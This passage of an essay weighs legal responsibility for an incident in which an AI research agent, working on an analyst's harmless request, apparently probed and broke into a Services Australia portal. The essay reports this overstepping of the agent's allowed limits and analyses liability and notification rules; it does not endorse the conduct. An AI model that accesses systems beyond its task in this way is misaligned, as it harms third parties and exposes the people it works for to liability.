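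The deploying business chose the agent, gave it network access and expected to profit from its work. It can limit which websites the agent may reach and keep the logs. Employers are commonly liable for what their employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer forbade it, and a victim could fairly ask why she should be worse off because the business used software instead of an employee. But the consultancy may not have been careless, since research agents are ordinarily given access to the public web, and the portal was on it.

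The case against the analyst is weak. She started the task, but her request was harmless and she never saw the step that caused the damage. That would change if she had told the agent to get unpublished figures by whatever means it could, or if she had seen it probing the server and let it continue. Holding her responsible merely for typing the request would penalize the person least able to prevent the act.

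On these facts, the developer should carry most of the responsibility, because the fault is in how the model pursues an ordinary goal. The business should carry more if it removed safeguards, gave the agent access it didn't need for the task, or ignored alerts. A court would probably need both companies' records to apportion the blame.

Contracts often assign responsibility differently. TecnoAndroid found that the makers of coding agents leave it with the user. This is partly reasonable, since the customer knows what it wants the agent for and can insure against the risks of that use. But a small consultancy has little power to negotiate, and it could end up paying for a defect that only the vendor could have found. Such terms also bind only the companies that accept them. Services Australia would not have been a party to the contract between the vendor and the consultancy, so the contract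 couldn't remove any claim it had against either of them. The contract would only determine which of the two finally paid.

Any of these rules works only if the victim finds out about the breach. Services Australia would probably never have learned of the break-in if OpenAI hadn't searched its old records and written to the agency. Information Age reports that the incident has strengthened the Australian government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027, and a deadline for notifying victims would be a sensible part of that legislation. If OpenAI had been required to notify victims within seven days of documenting the breach, Services Australia would have received its email by 19 August instead of 10 September. The law would also have to require companies to keep and check records of what their agents do, because otherwise it would be safest for a company not to look for breaches.
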